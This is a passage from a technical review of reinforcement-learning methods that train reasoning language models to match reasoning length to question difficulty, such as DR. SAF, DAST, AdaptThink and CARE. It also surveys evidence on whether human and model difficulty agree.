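Here $\ell$ is the answer's length, including its reasoning, and $\tilde{\ell}$ is the median length of the right answers in the group. If the group has no right answers, $\tilde{\ell}$ is the average length of all 12 answers. With 12 attempts, a success rate above 90% means 11 or 12 right answers, and one below 10% means none or one. If there are two to ten right answers, neither length bonus applies. Both bonuses, $\delta_{\text{comp}}$ and $\delta_{\text{ext}}$, are smaller than the reward for a right answer.

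The bonus for long attempts at nearly hopeless questions is meant to encourage exploration, but it may not work, because it rewards length whether or not the extra reasoning gets any closer to the answer.

The reward for self-judgement is

$$R_{\text{aware}}(y) = \begin{cases} +\alpha_1 & \text{if } p \ge 90\% \text{ and the model judged the question mastered} \\ +\alpha_1 & \text{if } p < 90\% \text{ and the model judged it not mastered} \\ -\alpha_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

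By this formula, a wrong answer can still earn $\alpha_1$ if the model correctly judged that it hadn't mastered the question.

The last component protects right answers. Ordinary GRPO turns each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean score $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If most answers are right and the short ones earn a bonus, a longer right answer can fall below the mean, and training then makes it less likely. Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss of ability "boundary collapse". They prevent it by lowering the reference level to the score of the worst right answer whenever that is below the mean:

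$$\mu' = \min\left(\mu,\ \min_{y \in C} R(y)\right), \qquad A(y) = \frac{R(y) - \mu'}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

$C$ is the set of right answers and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. No right answer can then have a negative advantage. (The main text of the 2025 preprint has "max" in place of the first "min", an error that Chen and colleagues corrected in the version published at the AAAI conference.)

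### One question, twelve attempts

Suppose the training question is the bat-and-ball puzzle, and the model gets it right in 11 of 12 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't give the sizes of their rewards, so this example uses 0.5 for both length bonuses and 0.2 for both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. Six of the right answers are at or below the median length, so they earn the bonus.

| Attempts | Correct | Length | Self-judgement | Score | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, DR. SAF |
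|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right and short, judged mastered | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | +0.81 | +1.99 |
| 4 right but longer, judged mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.30 | +0.89 |
| 1 right but longer, judged not mastered | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.18 | 0 |
| 1 wrong and long, judged mastered | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.51 | −1.33 |

The mean score is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 0.45. Ordinary GRPO would discourage five of the eleven right answers because they score below the mean. DR. SAF uses 0.8, the lowest score of any right answer, as its baseline, so it discourages only the wrong answer. The short right answers still have the largest advantage, so training shifts the model towards them.

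If the model had got seven of the twelve right, length would not have affected the reward, and training would have favoured right answers of any length. If it had got none right, an attempt longer than average with an accurate self-judgement would have scored 0.7, and a shorter one 0.2. As a model improves, the reward for the same question can therefore switch from favouring longer attempts to favouring shorter ones without anybody relabelling the question.

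The model may rarely train on the same question twice. The published settings appear to use eight questions per training step, and the longest training curves run to about 500 steps, which makes about 4,000 questions from a training set of 5,000. If so, the adjustment must work mainly through the effect of the model's results on one question on how it handles similar ones.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that DR. SAF is more accurate than a uniform length penalty that produces the same average length. The proof assumes that shortening the reasoning reduces accuracy only on questions the model hasn't mastered, and that DR. SAF leaves the length on those questions roughly unchanged. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The assumption about length also fits the results poorly. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model was right about half the time on AIME 2024,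 and DR. SAF cut its average length there from 10,200 tokens to 6,288, although the model may have mastered some of those questions.

### Other methods that train a model to set its own length

Chen and colleagues say they are the first to point out that human difficulty labels don't match what models need, but other researchers had already made a large part of this argument. In *DAST*, first released in March 2025, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticised token budgets as "often manually set" and aimed to match each budget to the question's "perceived difficulty for the current model".

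#### DAST

DAST has the model answer each training question 20 times and then calculates a budget:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p \cdot \bar{L} + (1-p) \cdot L_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the share of right answers, $\bar{L}$ is their average length and $L_{\max}$ is the longest output allowed, which was 4,096 tokens. If the model gets 15 of 20 answers right and those 15 average 1,000 tokens, the budget is 750 + 1,024 = 1,774 tokens. If it gets none right, the budget is the full 4,096.

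A right answer then scores higher the further it falls below the budget. In the example, it scores 0.75 at half the budget, 0.5 at the budget and 0.1 at twice the budget. A wrong answer scores −0.55 at half the budget but −0.1 once it reaches the budget, because DAST treats giving up early as the worse failure. DAST uses these scores to pick pairs of answers, preferring the shorter of two right answers and the longer of two wrong ones, and trains the model on those preferences. DR. SAF follows very similar logic, also rewarding short right answers and long wrong ones.

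Shen and colleagues found that DAST shortened a distilled 32-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 by 46% while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.8%. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of three problems out of 30, with 2% more tokens.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe DAST's difficulty and length as "fixed based on human prior". DAST computes the budget once, before training, from the model's own results, and never updates it. The budget is therefore fixed, but it isn't based on people's views about difficulty. The fair criticism is that DAST's measurements go out of date.

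#### AdaptThink

Chen and colleagues apply the same description to AdaptThink, and it fits no better. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, train a model to choose between full reasoning and none, which it does by starting its output with the end-of-thinking token. Each answer's advantage is

$$A(x,y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{no reasoning}] + R(x,y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

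$R(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ is right and 0 otherwise. $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the starting model's success rate on the question over 16 attempts. The bonus $\delta$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. Training therefore favours skipping the reasoning when the success rate without it is less than five percentage points below both the starting model's rate and the rate of the model's current attempts that do reason.

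The starting model never skips its reasoning, so ordinary training would give it no examples of skipping to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore force half of the training answers to begin with the end-of-thinking token and the other half with a word such as "Alright".

AdaptThink's training rule does not use the difficulty levels of competition problems, although the experiments that motivated the method and its evaluation do. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model skipped reasoning in 6.3% of its answers and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 40.4%. Zhang and colleagues stopped the two training runs at different points, which may explain part of the gap, but a method that followed human difficulty ratings would not be expected to produce such different rates on the same 30 problems.

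The method measures the model's current success rates in both modes throughout training, so only the comparison with the starting model is out of date by the end.

#### AdaCtrl

*AdaCtrl* does start from outside labels. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took problems from DeepMath, which grades difficulty from 1 to 9, and counted levels up to 5 as easy. They first fine-tuned a model on 4,000 short solutions to easy problems and 4,000 long solutions to hard ones, each starting with an "Easy" or "Hard" tag.

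Reinforcement learning then replaces those labels with ones based on the model's own success rate. The model answers each question 16 times, and the right tag is "Easy" if its success rate exceeds a threshold and "Hard" otherwise. An answer earns up to 0.5 for the right tag. An answer that the model has tagged "Easy" earns up to another 0.5 for brevity, or nothing extra if it is as long as the longest in the group. AdaCtrl relabelled questions during training in May 2025, three months before the DR. SAF preprint.

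Users can also add the tag themselves. On MATH-500, forcing "Easy" gave 70.8% accuracy with 653 tokens, forcing "Hard" gave 71.2% with 5,960, and letting the model choose gave 74.0% with 3,196.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that AdaCtrl used 62% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than a model trained only on long reasoning, and was 7.2 points more accurate. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which they built both, scored 73.0% with 629 tokens. AdaCtrl used five times as many tokens and scored one point higher. The gain was larger on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 21.3%.

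#### SelfBudgeter

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a token budget before its solution. It sets a ceiling on the budget for each training question using the starting model's own answer. If that answer was right, its length is the ceiling, because the model evidently needs no more. If it was wrong, any budget is acceptable.

The reward has three parts:

- A penalty applies if the stated budget exceeds the ceiling.
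- The answer gets the minimum score for its group, right or wrong, if its length misses the stated budget by more than a set fraction.
- Within that range, right answers score best at the short end and wrong answers at the long end.

For instance, with a budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 20%, a right answer would score best at 800 tokens and a wrong one at 1,200.

Li and colleagues report that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on MATH-500 (86.9%, against 86.7% before) while using about half as many tokens (2,667, down from 5,387). On AIME 2025 it scored 30.0% with 12,242 tokens, against 28.9% with 22,159 before. Users can also estimate roughly how long they will wait from the stated budget, and they can replace that budget with their own.

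#### Self-Braking Tuning

Zhao and colleagues' method edits the reasoning traces that a model learns from. They split each trace into steps and give it an overthinking score:

$$S = 0.1\,\kappa + 0.9\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{first}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $n_{\text{first}}$ is the number of steps up to the first right answer, $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps in the trace, and $\kappa$ is the share of words that come from a list that includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". One version keeps the first two solutions in the trace. The other adds steps one at a time until the score passes 0.2. Since $\kappa$ contributes little, the 0.2 cutoff allows about two more steps after a right answer that took seven steps, and about twenty after one that took seventy.

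Where they cut the reasoning, they insert a sentence such as "I've gotten the same answer multiple times, time to end the thinking." They leave a little of the redundant reasoning after it but exclude that part from what the model learns to imitate. The cutting happens only in the training data, and after training the model stops on its own.

The resulting model needs no external control when it is used, but it still depends on human choices. Zhao and colleagues chose the word list, the weights and the threshold, and they acknowledge that the threshold may need manual tuning for other tasks. The training traces come from DeepSeek-R1, so a small model also learns to stop where a much larger one had reasoned enough. In their tests, the version that keeps two solutions cut a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's tokens by 31% and lowered its average accuracy from 78.2% to 75.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter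 Llama model, the step-by-step version halved the tokens and accuracy rose by 0.6 points.

#### Where each method gets its measure of difficulty

| Method | Source of the difficulty signal | When the method measures it |
|---|---|---|
| DAST | 20 answers from the model itself | Once, before training |
| AdaptThink | 16 answers from the starting model, plus current answers in both modes | Before and during training |
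| AdaCtrl | DeepMath's levels, then 16 answers from the model itself | Before and during training |
| SelfBudgeter | Length of the starting model's right answer | Once, before training |
| Self-Braking Tuning | Where another model's trace first reaches the right answer | Once, before training |
| DR. SAF | 12 answers from the model itself | During training |

### What the results support

Chen and colleagues tested DR. SAF on six sets of mathematics questions. These are their results for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters (R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B), with average tokens in brackets:

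| Question set | Untouched model | Uniform length penalty | AdaptThink | DR. SAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school problems | 92.4% (1,833) | 87.2% (263) | 91.0% (309) | 88.1% (162) |
| MATH-500 | 90.8% (3,854) | 89.1% (2,121) | 92.0% (1,875) | 88.3% (1,061) |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% (6,476) | 82.5% (4,411) | 85.0% (4,265) | 90.0% (3,096) |
| OlympiadBench | 66.1% (7,789) | 59.8% (4,919) | 58.4% (5,988) | 59.4% (3,259) |
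| AIME 2024 | 49.2% (10,200) | 51.9% (7,464) | 55.6% (8,599) | 50.6% (6,288) |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0% (10,518) | 33.3% (8,902) | 38.3% (10,380) | 38.2% (6,764) |

DR. SAF produced the shortest responses on all six sets. On average, it used 49% fewer tokens than the untouched model and was 1.5 points less accurate. It used 34% fewer tokens than AdaptThink and was about one point less accurate.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a mistake matters. On MATH-500, AdaptThink used 814 more tokens per question than DR. SAF and scored 3.7 percentage points higher, which is about 22,000 extra tokens for each extra right answer. At the Fable price of $40 per million tokens, that costs 88 cents. This might be too much for someone marking homework at scale, but most people with an important question would pay it.

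#### The efficiency measure

Chen and colleagues base their claim to the best results on "token efficiency", which is accuracy divided by average length. On MATH-500, DR. SAF scores 8.32, AdaptThink 4.91 and the untouched model 2.36. The measure favours short answers so strongly that a much less accurate model can score higher. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 12% of the problems correctly with an average of 1,016 tokens and scored 1.18, while DR. SAF answered 50.6% correctly and scored 0.80.

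Zhu and Li's survey describes an alternative measure that squares accuracy before dividing by length, which makes it harder for brevity to make up for wrong answers. On AIME 2024, DR. SAF leads with 0.41, followed by AdaptThink with 0.36 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 0.14. DR. SAF also leads AdaptThink on MATH-500, by 7.3 to 4.5. The ranking of these two methods therefore doesn't depend on the flaw in the original measure, though any single ratio still includes someone's judgement about how to weigh tokens against mistakes.

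The headline gain of 6.59 times in token efficiency comes mostly from the primary-school problems, where responses shrank from 1,833 tokens to 162. On the other five sets, the gain was between 1.7 and 3.5 times. The primary-school figure also depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured the same unmodified model at 682 tokens on those problems, with 87.9% accuracy, which would make DR. SAF's cut 76% instead of 91%.

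The table also mixes sources. Its AdaptThink results for the primary-school problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 exactly match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper, as do its results for DAST, which Zhang and colleagues had retrained on a different set of problems. The retrained version scored 89.6% on MATH-500 with 2,162 tokens, whereas Shen and colleagues' original scored 93.6% with 3,309. Differences of a few points between rows may therefore come from the test conditions.

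#### A second model and a more extreme version

The comparison with a uniform length penalty on a second model is cleaner, because Chen and colleagues ran both methods themselves. On an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3, DR. SAF averaged 79.4% accuracy and 5,493 tokens across the six sets. The uniform penalty averaged 77.0% and 6,914 tokens, and the untouched model 76.5% and 12,527. The untouched model's responses to the AIME problems averaged about 20,000 tokens under a cap of 32,768, so some probably reached the cap before finishing, and some of the gain over that model may come from finishing more often.

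Chen and colleagues also trained the first model further, to produce extremely short responses. They report that this version beats ordinary models by more than 16 points in accuracy, based on a comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Compared with the untouched reasoning model, the short-response version lost about nine points on average, and its accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 90% to 75%.

### Which parts of DR. SAF did the work

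Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the results over five of the six sets:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full DR. SAF | 75.3% | 2,773 |
| Without the reward for self-judgement | 75.0% | 3,220 |
| Uniform length penalty instead of the adaptive one | 67.5% | 2,105 |
| Without protection for right answers | 67.9% | 2,544 |

The method is named after its reward for self-judgement, but removing that reward lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and increased length by 16%. During training, the share of questions the model judged it had mastered moved closer to its actual accuracy on each test set. This shows better calibration on average, which a model could achieve without knowing which particular questions it had mastered.

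Replacing the adaptive length reward with a uniform penalty lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and cut token use by 24%. Chen and colleagues' text describes the 7.74% as the fall in length, but their figures show it is the fall in accuracy. The drop in accuracy supports adjusting length to difficulty, though the comparison was with a penalty that ignored difficulty, not with one based on human ratings.

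Protecting right answers contributed 7.4 points, almost as much, and it doesn't depend on who judges difficulty. Developers could add the same safeguard to a method that uses human labels. Some of DR. SAF's advantage over its rivals may therefore come from this safeguard.

The results also include FEDH, a length penalty that Chen and colleagues class as relying on a human-defined length prior. On the first model, FEDH scored 88.5% on MATH-500 with 1,306 tokens, roughly level with DR. SAF's 88.3% with 1,061. On AIME 2024, it scored 42.3%, more than eight points below DR. SAF, and used about 1,000 more tokens. We would expect this pattern if the objection were right, but the two methods differ in much more than the source of their difficulty estimates.

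A direct test would replace the measured success rates in DR. SAF with people's difficulty ratings and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. Huang and colleagues report the closest comparison, between two models that started from the same fine-tuning on DeepMath's difficulty levels. One then trained only on whether its answers were right. The other, AdaCtrl, also trained on tags from its own success rate and on the length of answers it had tagged "Easy". AdaCtrl was 0.3 points more accurate on primary-school problems with 6% fewer tokens, and one point more accurate on MATH-500 with 16% fewer. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it was 2.9 and 4.6 points more accurate with answers of almost the same length, which is about one extra problem in each set of 30.

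## Does what people find hard match what the model finds hard?

The objection to human difficulty labels depends on the claim that people and models often find different questions hard. The evidence is mixed, largely because researchers measure human difficulty in different ways. Experts' ratings of a question's difficulty are a poor guide to how models will do on it. The share of people who get it wrong, or the time they take to answer, is a better guide but still leaves much unexplained.

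### Expert ratings of audio questions

The largest mismatch comes from questions about sound recordings. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (Sheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds from the MMAU benchmark, whose experts had rated each question easy, medium or hard. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 54% of the easy questions right, 72% of the medium ones and 41% of the hard ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, scored 52%, 78% and 56%. Both models did best on the medium questions, so the experts' ratings did not reliably match how difficult the questions were for them.

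Sheng and colleagues then made a second set of labels from model results. Four models, including these two, each answered every question once, and each question's label depended on how many models got it right.

| Experts' label | Easy for models | Medium for models | Hard for models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97 | 68 | 93 | 258 |
| Medium | 338 | 91 | 81 | 510 |
| Hard | 92 | 55 | 85 | 232 |

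The models' labels differed from the experts' on 727 questions, or 73%. At least 296 had to differ, because the two schemes put different numbers of questions at each level. Shuffling the models' labels at random would have made about 695 differ, so the models and experts agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. The models' labels were "hard" for 36% of the questions the experts labelled easy and 37% of those the experts labelled hard.

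Trace length also matched the models' difficulty labels better than the experts'. Qwen2.5-Omni wrote an average of 152 tokens on questions the experts called easy, 80 on medium ones and 122 on hard ones. Under the models' labels, the averages rose from 90 to 122 to 135. Sheng and colleagues conclude that training a model on human labels may conflict with what that model finds difficult.

This is only one benchmark, and it is flawed. Sheng and colleagues describe the quality of its questions and recordings as relatively poor, and Gemini scored 77% on a corrected version, up from 66% on the original. The comparison of labels used the original version, where a badly worded question or a muffled recording can make every model fail a task that an expert considers easy.

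The models' labels also have weaknesses. They pool four systems, so they describe difficulty for models in general, and each model had only one try per question. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 91%, 44% and 11% on the questions labelled easy, medium and hard for models, but this result is partly circular because its own right answers helped decide which questions counted as easy. Its uneven scores under the experts' labels don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of a mismatch.

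### Ratings and school grades for written questions

Labels that people assign do little better on written questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing school exams, in which the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

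$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. Fitting the formula to all the results at once estimates each question's difficulty without relying on human judgments of it.

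Kordi and colleagues compared these estimates with school grades, experts' ratings, the type of thinking a question requires, and the length of questions and answers. On ARC, a set of school science questions, every correlation was weak. On MMLU-Pro, most were near zero or negative. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on competition mathematics and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on primary-school problems. Neither measure was reliable across datasets, as the number of steps correlated at −0.08 on competition mathematics and answer length at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

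I think this is evidence against assigned labels more than against human difficulty itself. A school grade records when pupils usually learn a topic, and many questions for older pupils are easy once they have learned the topic. Competition levels have a similar weakness. *DyCon* found only a moderate correlation between trace length and the published levels of competition problems, and it suggests that this may be partly because the levels are coarse. *Think How to Think*, which trains models to label questions as simple or difficult, relied on levels of this kind.

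### Exam results

Exam results show which questions people got wrong. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exams of 2014 to 2025, along with the share of candidates who got each one wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people take the exam each year.

The candidates' error rate was a fairly good predictor of how much the models wrote. With reasoning on, its correlation with output length was 0.59, and each extra percentage point of human error was associated with about 102 more tokens. On that trend, a question that 90% of candidates missed would get about 8,000 more tokens than one that 10% missed.

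How hard people found a question was a weaker predictor of whether the models were right. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in the models' average accuracy with reasoning off, and 18% with reasoning on. The examiners' point values explained 15% and 5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the point values, because every question was worth either three or four points, which limits how much they can explain.

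Some of the unexplained variation also reflects how good the models have become. Gemini 3 Pro missed only two questions at high effort, scoring 99.4%. No measure of difficulty can predict failures this rare, although human error rates might still help predict how much reasoning such a model will use.

Models also seem to pick up human difficulty from the question alone, which helps explain why wording-based classifiers work at all. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained simple probes on the internal activity of 60 models after they had read a question but before they answered. For contest mathematics, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty measured from human results. For primary-school problems, the best rank correlation was 0.58, with difficulty measured from the results of many models.

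Lugoloobi and Russell also followed a small mathematics model through reinforcement learning. The probe for human difficulty improved as training went on, and the probe for model-derived difficulty got worse. They take this as a reason to trust human labels, which stay valid while models change.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the two kinds of label came from different sets of questions. Contest problems probably vary more in difficulty than primary-school sums, which would make them easier to rank. The model-derived labels also came from other models and stayed fixed throughout training. Their decline therefore fits Chen, Peng and colleagues' argument that a model's difficulty estimates need updating as it learns, which is what DR. SAF does. A model can also represent how hard people find a question without finding it hard itself.

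### Response times and trace length

Another way to compare people with models is to correlate the time people take on a question with the number of tokens a model writes. De Varda and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, as Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. The correlation averaged 0.57 among questions of the same type, and rose to 0.97 when they compared the averages for seven types of task.

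The higher figure is a poor guide to single questions, because averaging removes most of the noise in people's response times. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which covers content-moderation decisions about pairs of posts, calculates that this noise would limit any predictor to a correlation of 0.43 with the least averaged data and 0.99 with the most averaged. Trace length came close to the limit at every level of averaging, which is good evidence that people and the model find the same decisions hard. But a token budget applies to one question at a time, and at that level even a perfect predictor would correlate only modestly with people's response times.

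Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how hard a model is told to think. They ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on six types of task at low, medium and high effort. Correlations between token counts and human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task, and they barely changed with effort. In arithmetic, problems with more digits, more numbers or a carry usually take people longer, and the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

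The result about effort is weaker than it sounds because the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces on these tasks, and almost not at all on arithmetic. This left little for the experiment to detect. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, although they leaned towards no effect.

Hu and Wang cite an earlier result that may matter more for reasoning limits. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's traces, the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Much of the research on limiting reasoning, including the main tests of DR. SAF, uses distilled models like these. What people find hard may be a worse guide to what these models find hard than it is for the models they imitate.

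#### Long traces that fail

A longer trace doesn't show that the model needed the extra tokens. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026; not Hu's co-author) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' released data. The main test used 400 visual puzzles that people solve by editing a grid. Five reasoning models wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, showed no such pattern.

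Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People took about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Wang suggests that people sometimes give up when they see little chance of progress, while models keep writing. Failed traces also contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of the same length.

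The pattern was similar on questions about everyday physical and social situations, though the human result could be due to chance. On relational reasoning questions, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors. The data contain only one trace per model for each question, so the comparison is mostly between different models on the same puzzle. Repeated attempts by one model might look different.

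If the pattern holds, people and models can agree about which questions are hard and still differ in how much reasoning is worthwhile. Budgets copied from the lengths models choose would give many of the extra tokens to attempts that fail anyway. To separate the two, Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to the same models and questions and measuring how accuracy changes. That would give a better estimate of the shortest sufficient reasoning, which can't be inferred from the length of an uncut trace.

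#### Maps and street photographs

People's response times can predict both how long models' reasoning traces are and how often models fail. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) showed people and models a map of a road junction and a photograph taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They sorted 200 questions into thirds by how long people took. Gemini 3 Pro got 82% of the quickest third right, 65% of the middle third and 50% of the slowest. Qwen3-VL-235B got 50%, 48% and 31%, and the last is about what guessing would achieve. People's accuracy fell from 83% on the quickest third to 63% on the slowest.

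Each third contains only about 67 questions, so any model score could be off by around 12 points. Gemini's 32-point fall is still too large to be due to chance, and no model was used to sort the questions.

In the same benchmark, Gemini's accuracy was 59% at junctions where three roads meet at nearly even angles and 73% at junctions with a straight road running through, but people took about 15 seconds at both. Human response times would therefore not have predicted that the models had trouble with the first kind of junction.

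### Differences between models

Even a perfect human label gives one value per question, so it can't suit two models that find different questions hard. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, compared two closely related models with 1.5 billion parameters each: a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and DeepScaleR, which other researchers made by training that model further. Each model answered every question ten times, and Su and colleagues called a question easy for a model if all ten answers were right. These are the average trace lengths on competition mathematics:

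| Questions | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 (tokens) | DeepScaleR (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both models | 2,323 | 1,691 |
| Easy only for distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 3,126 | 2,962 |
| Easy only for DeepScaleR | 4,012 | 2,833 |

Each model reliably solved some questions that the other did not, although the two are the same size and share most of their training. This suggests that difficulty varies between models, but luck could explain much of the difference. If both models had a 95% chance of solving a question, each would get ten out of ten only 60% of the time, so nearly half of such questions would count as easy for one model and not for the other. Both models also wrote more on both groups of questions that only one of them reliably solved, as one would expect if those questions were borderline for both.

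Trace length was a poor measure of difficulty for the hardest problems. The distilled model averaged 6,500 tokens on competition problems that neither it nor DeepScaleR ever solved, and 7,387 on those that DeepScaleR sometimes solved but it never did. Su and colleagues suggest that a model may fail to recognise how hard a problem is when the problem is far beyond its ability. Many traces must have reached the cap of about 8,000 tokens, which makes these averages hard to interpret.

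The Korean exam gives stronger evidence. Among the 23 questions that at least 93% of candidates missed, a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters solved nine, and a version four times larger solved six. They solved only four of the same questions. A label based on human error rates would be almost the same for all 23 questions.

Park and colleagues also measured where reasoning helps each model. They took the questions that at most half the candidates missed (easy, $E$) and those that at least 76% missed (hard, $H$). In each group, they calculated the share of questions on which the model did worse than the candidates, $S$, out of those where the two differed. Their score compares how far that share falls when reasoning is switched on:

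$$\mathrm{DRG} = (S_H^{\text{off}} - S_H^{\text{on}}) - (S_E^{\text{off}} - S_E^{\text{on}})$$

For instance, if the share fell from 60% to 10% on hard questions and from 90% to 60% on easy ones, the score would be 50 − 30 = +20. A positive score means that reasoning helped most, relative to people, on questions that people find hard.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored +24.3 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored −4.0, although their overall accuracy was similar. A rule that gives more reasoning to questions people find hard would probably have suited the newer model much better. An operator who kept the same rule when switching versions could not have predicted this difference from overall accuracy.

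### Where human labels are good enough

Human error rates are probably good enough for roughly sorting exam and contest mathematics questions by difficulty, especially for a new model that nobody has tested yet. They are free when an exam board has already published them, and they don't change when the model does. Experts' judgements of difficulty are much less reliable, and on the audio questions they were no better than chance. Any measure of human difficulty is also a doubtful guide when a task depends on perception, when a model gets nearly everything right, or when two questions are similarly difficult. An operator with a few hundred questions and known answers can instead measure the model's success rate directly.

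None of this evidence shows that training on human labels produces a worse model. Sheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of label but trained only with difficulty signals from the model itself. A direct test is still needed, which would run DR. SAF with human error rates in place of the model's own success rates. Adding a version with shuffled labels would show whether matching length to difficulty helps at all. Every version would need the same proportions of easy, medium and hard questions, because otherwise one model might write less only because more of its questions were labelled easy.

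The gap in accuracy may be small. One of Sheng and colleagues' training methods penalises length more heavily on questions the model gets right in at least six of eight attempts. It scored 70.2% on the audio benchmark, compared with 69.2% to 69.6% for versions that applied the same penalty to every question. If two trained models gave different results on a tenth of the questions, a test would need nearly 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Detecting a difference in trace length would probably take far fewer.

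## What limits cost on easy, middling and hard questions

Limits on reasoning reduce accuracy most on questions that a model gets right some of the time. If a model nearly always solves a question, it usually reasons for longer than it needs to, and if it never solves the question, a limit can't lower its accuracy. This conflicts with the common rule that harder questions should always get more tokens.

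### Length matters most on half-solved questions

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested that rule on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 64 times. A question counted as hard for a model if its success rate was at most 25%, partially solvable if it was above 25% and up to 75%, and easy if it was higher.

A 3,000-token trace is long for a primary-school sum and short for a competition problem. They therefore measured each trace against the model's own right answers to the same question:

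$$z = \frac{L - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $L$ is the trace's length, and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to question $q$. If the right answers average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 800, a trace of 3,800 tokens scores +1 and one of 2,200 scores −1.

Without controlling for problem difficulty, a comparison of long and short traces would mostly compare hard problems with easy ones. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how well the problem alone can predict success. On public DeepSeek-R1 data, a score based only on the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 87% of the time.

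He and colleagues found a different pattern in each group:

- On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dropped slightly for unusually long traces.
- On partially solvable questions, accuracy peaked at or just below the typical length of a right answer, and fell for traces much shorter or longer than that.
- On hard questions, accuracy was low at every length.

Three more small models, from the Gemma and distilled DeepSeek families, showed broadly the same pattern, though less consistently.

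Part of this is arithmetic, since accuracy has little room to vary with length if a model solves a question 95% of the time. When length is measured relative to the lengths of right answers, accuracy also tends to peak near zero, because right answers cluster there by construction. The models set these lengths themselves, so a very long trace may be a sign that the model was already failing, and cutting it short would not necessarily have produced a right answer.

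The hard group also excludes questions with fewer than three right answers in 64 attempts, because He and colleagues could not calculate a typical length from so few. This removed almost exactly the questions the model never solved, which were 21 to 26 of the 500 competition problems. The flat line for hard questions therefore describes questions the model solves occasionally.

The partially solvable group contained only 20 to 36 of the 500 competition problems, depending on the model, so a limit that hurt only this group would lower the score on that set by a few points at most. The group would presumably be much larger on a harder set.

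#### Training on the model's own length preference

He and colleagues used these findings to design CARE, a training method that makes no assumption about whether hard questions need longer reasoning. It builds on GRPO, as DR. SAF does. The model answers each question 16 times, and the software compares the accuracy of the eight shorter answers with that of the eight longer ones. Each answer then earns

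$$r = y + d \cdot \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

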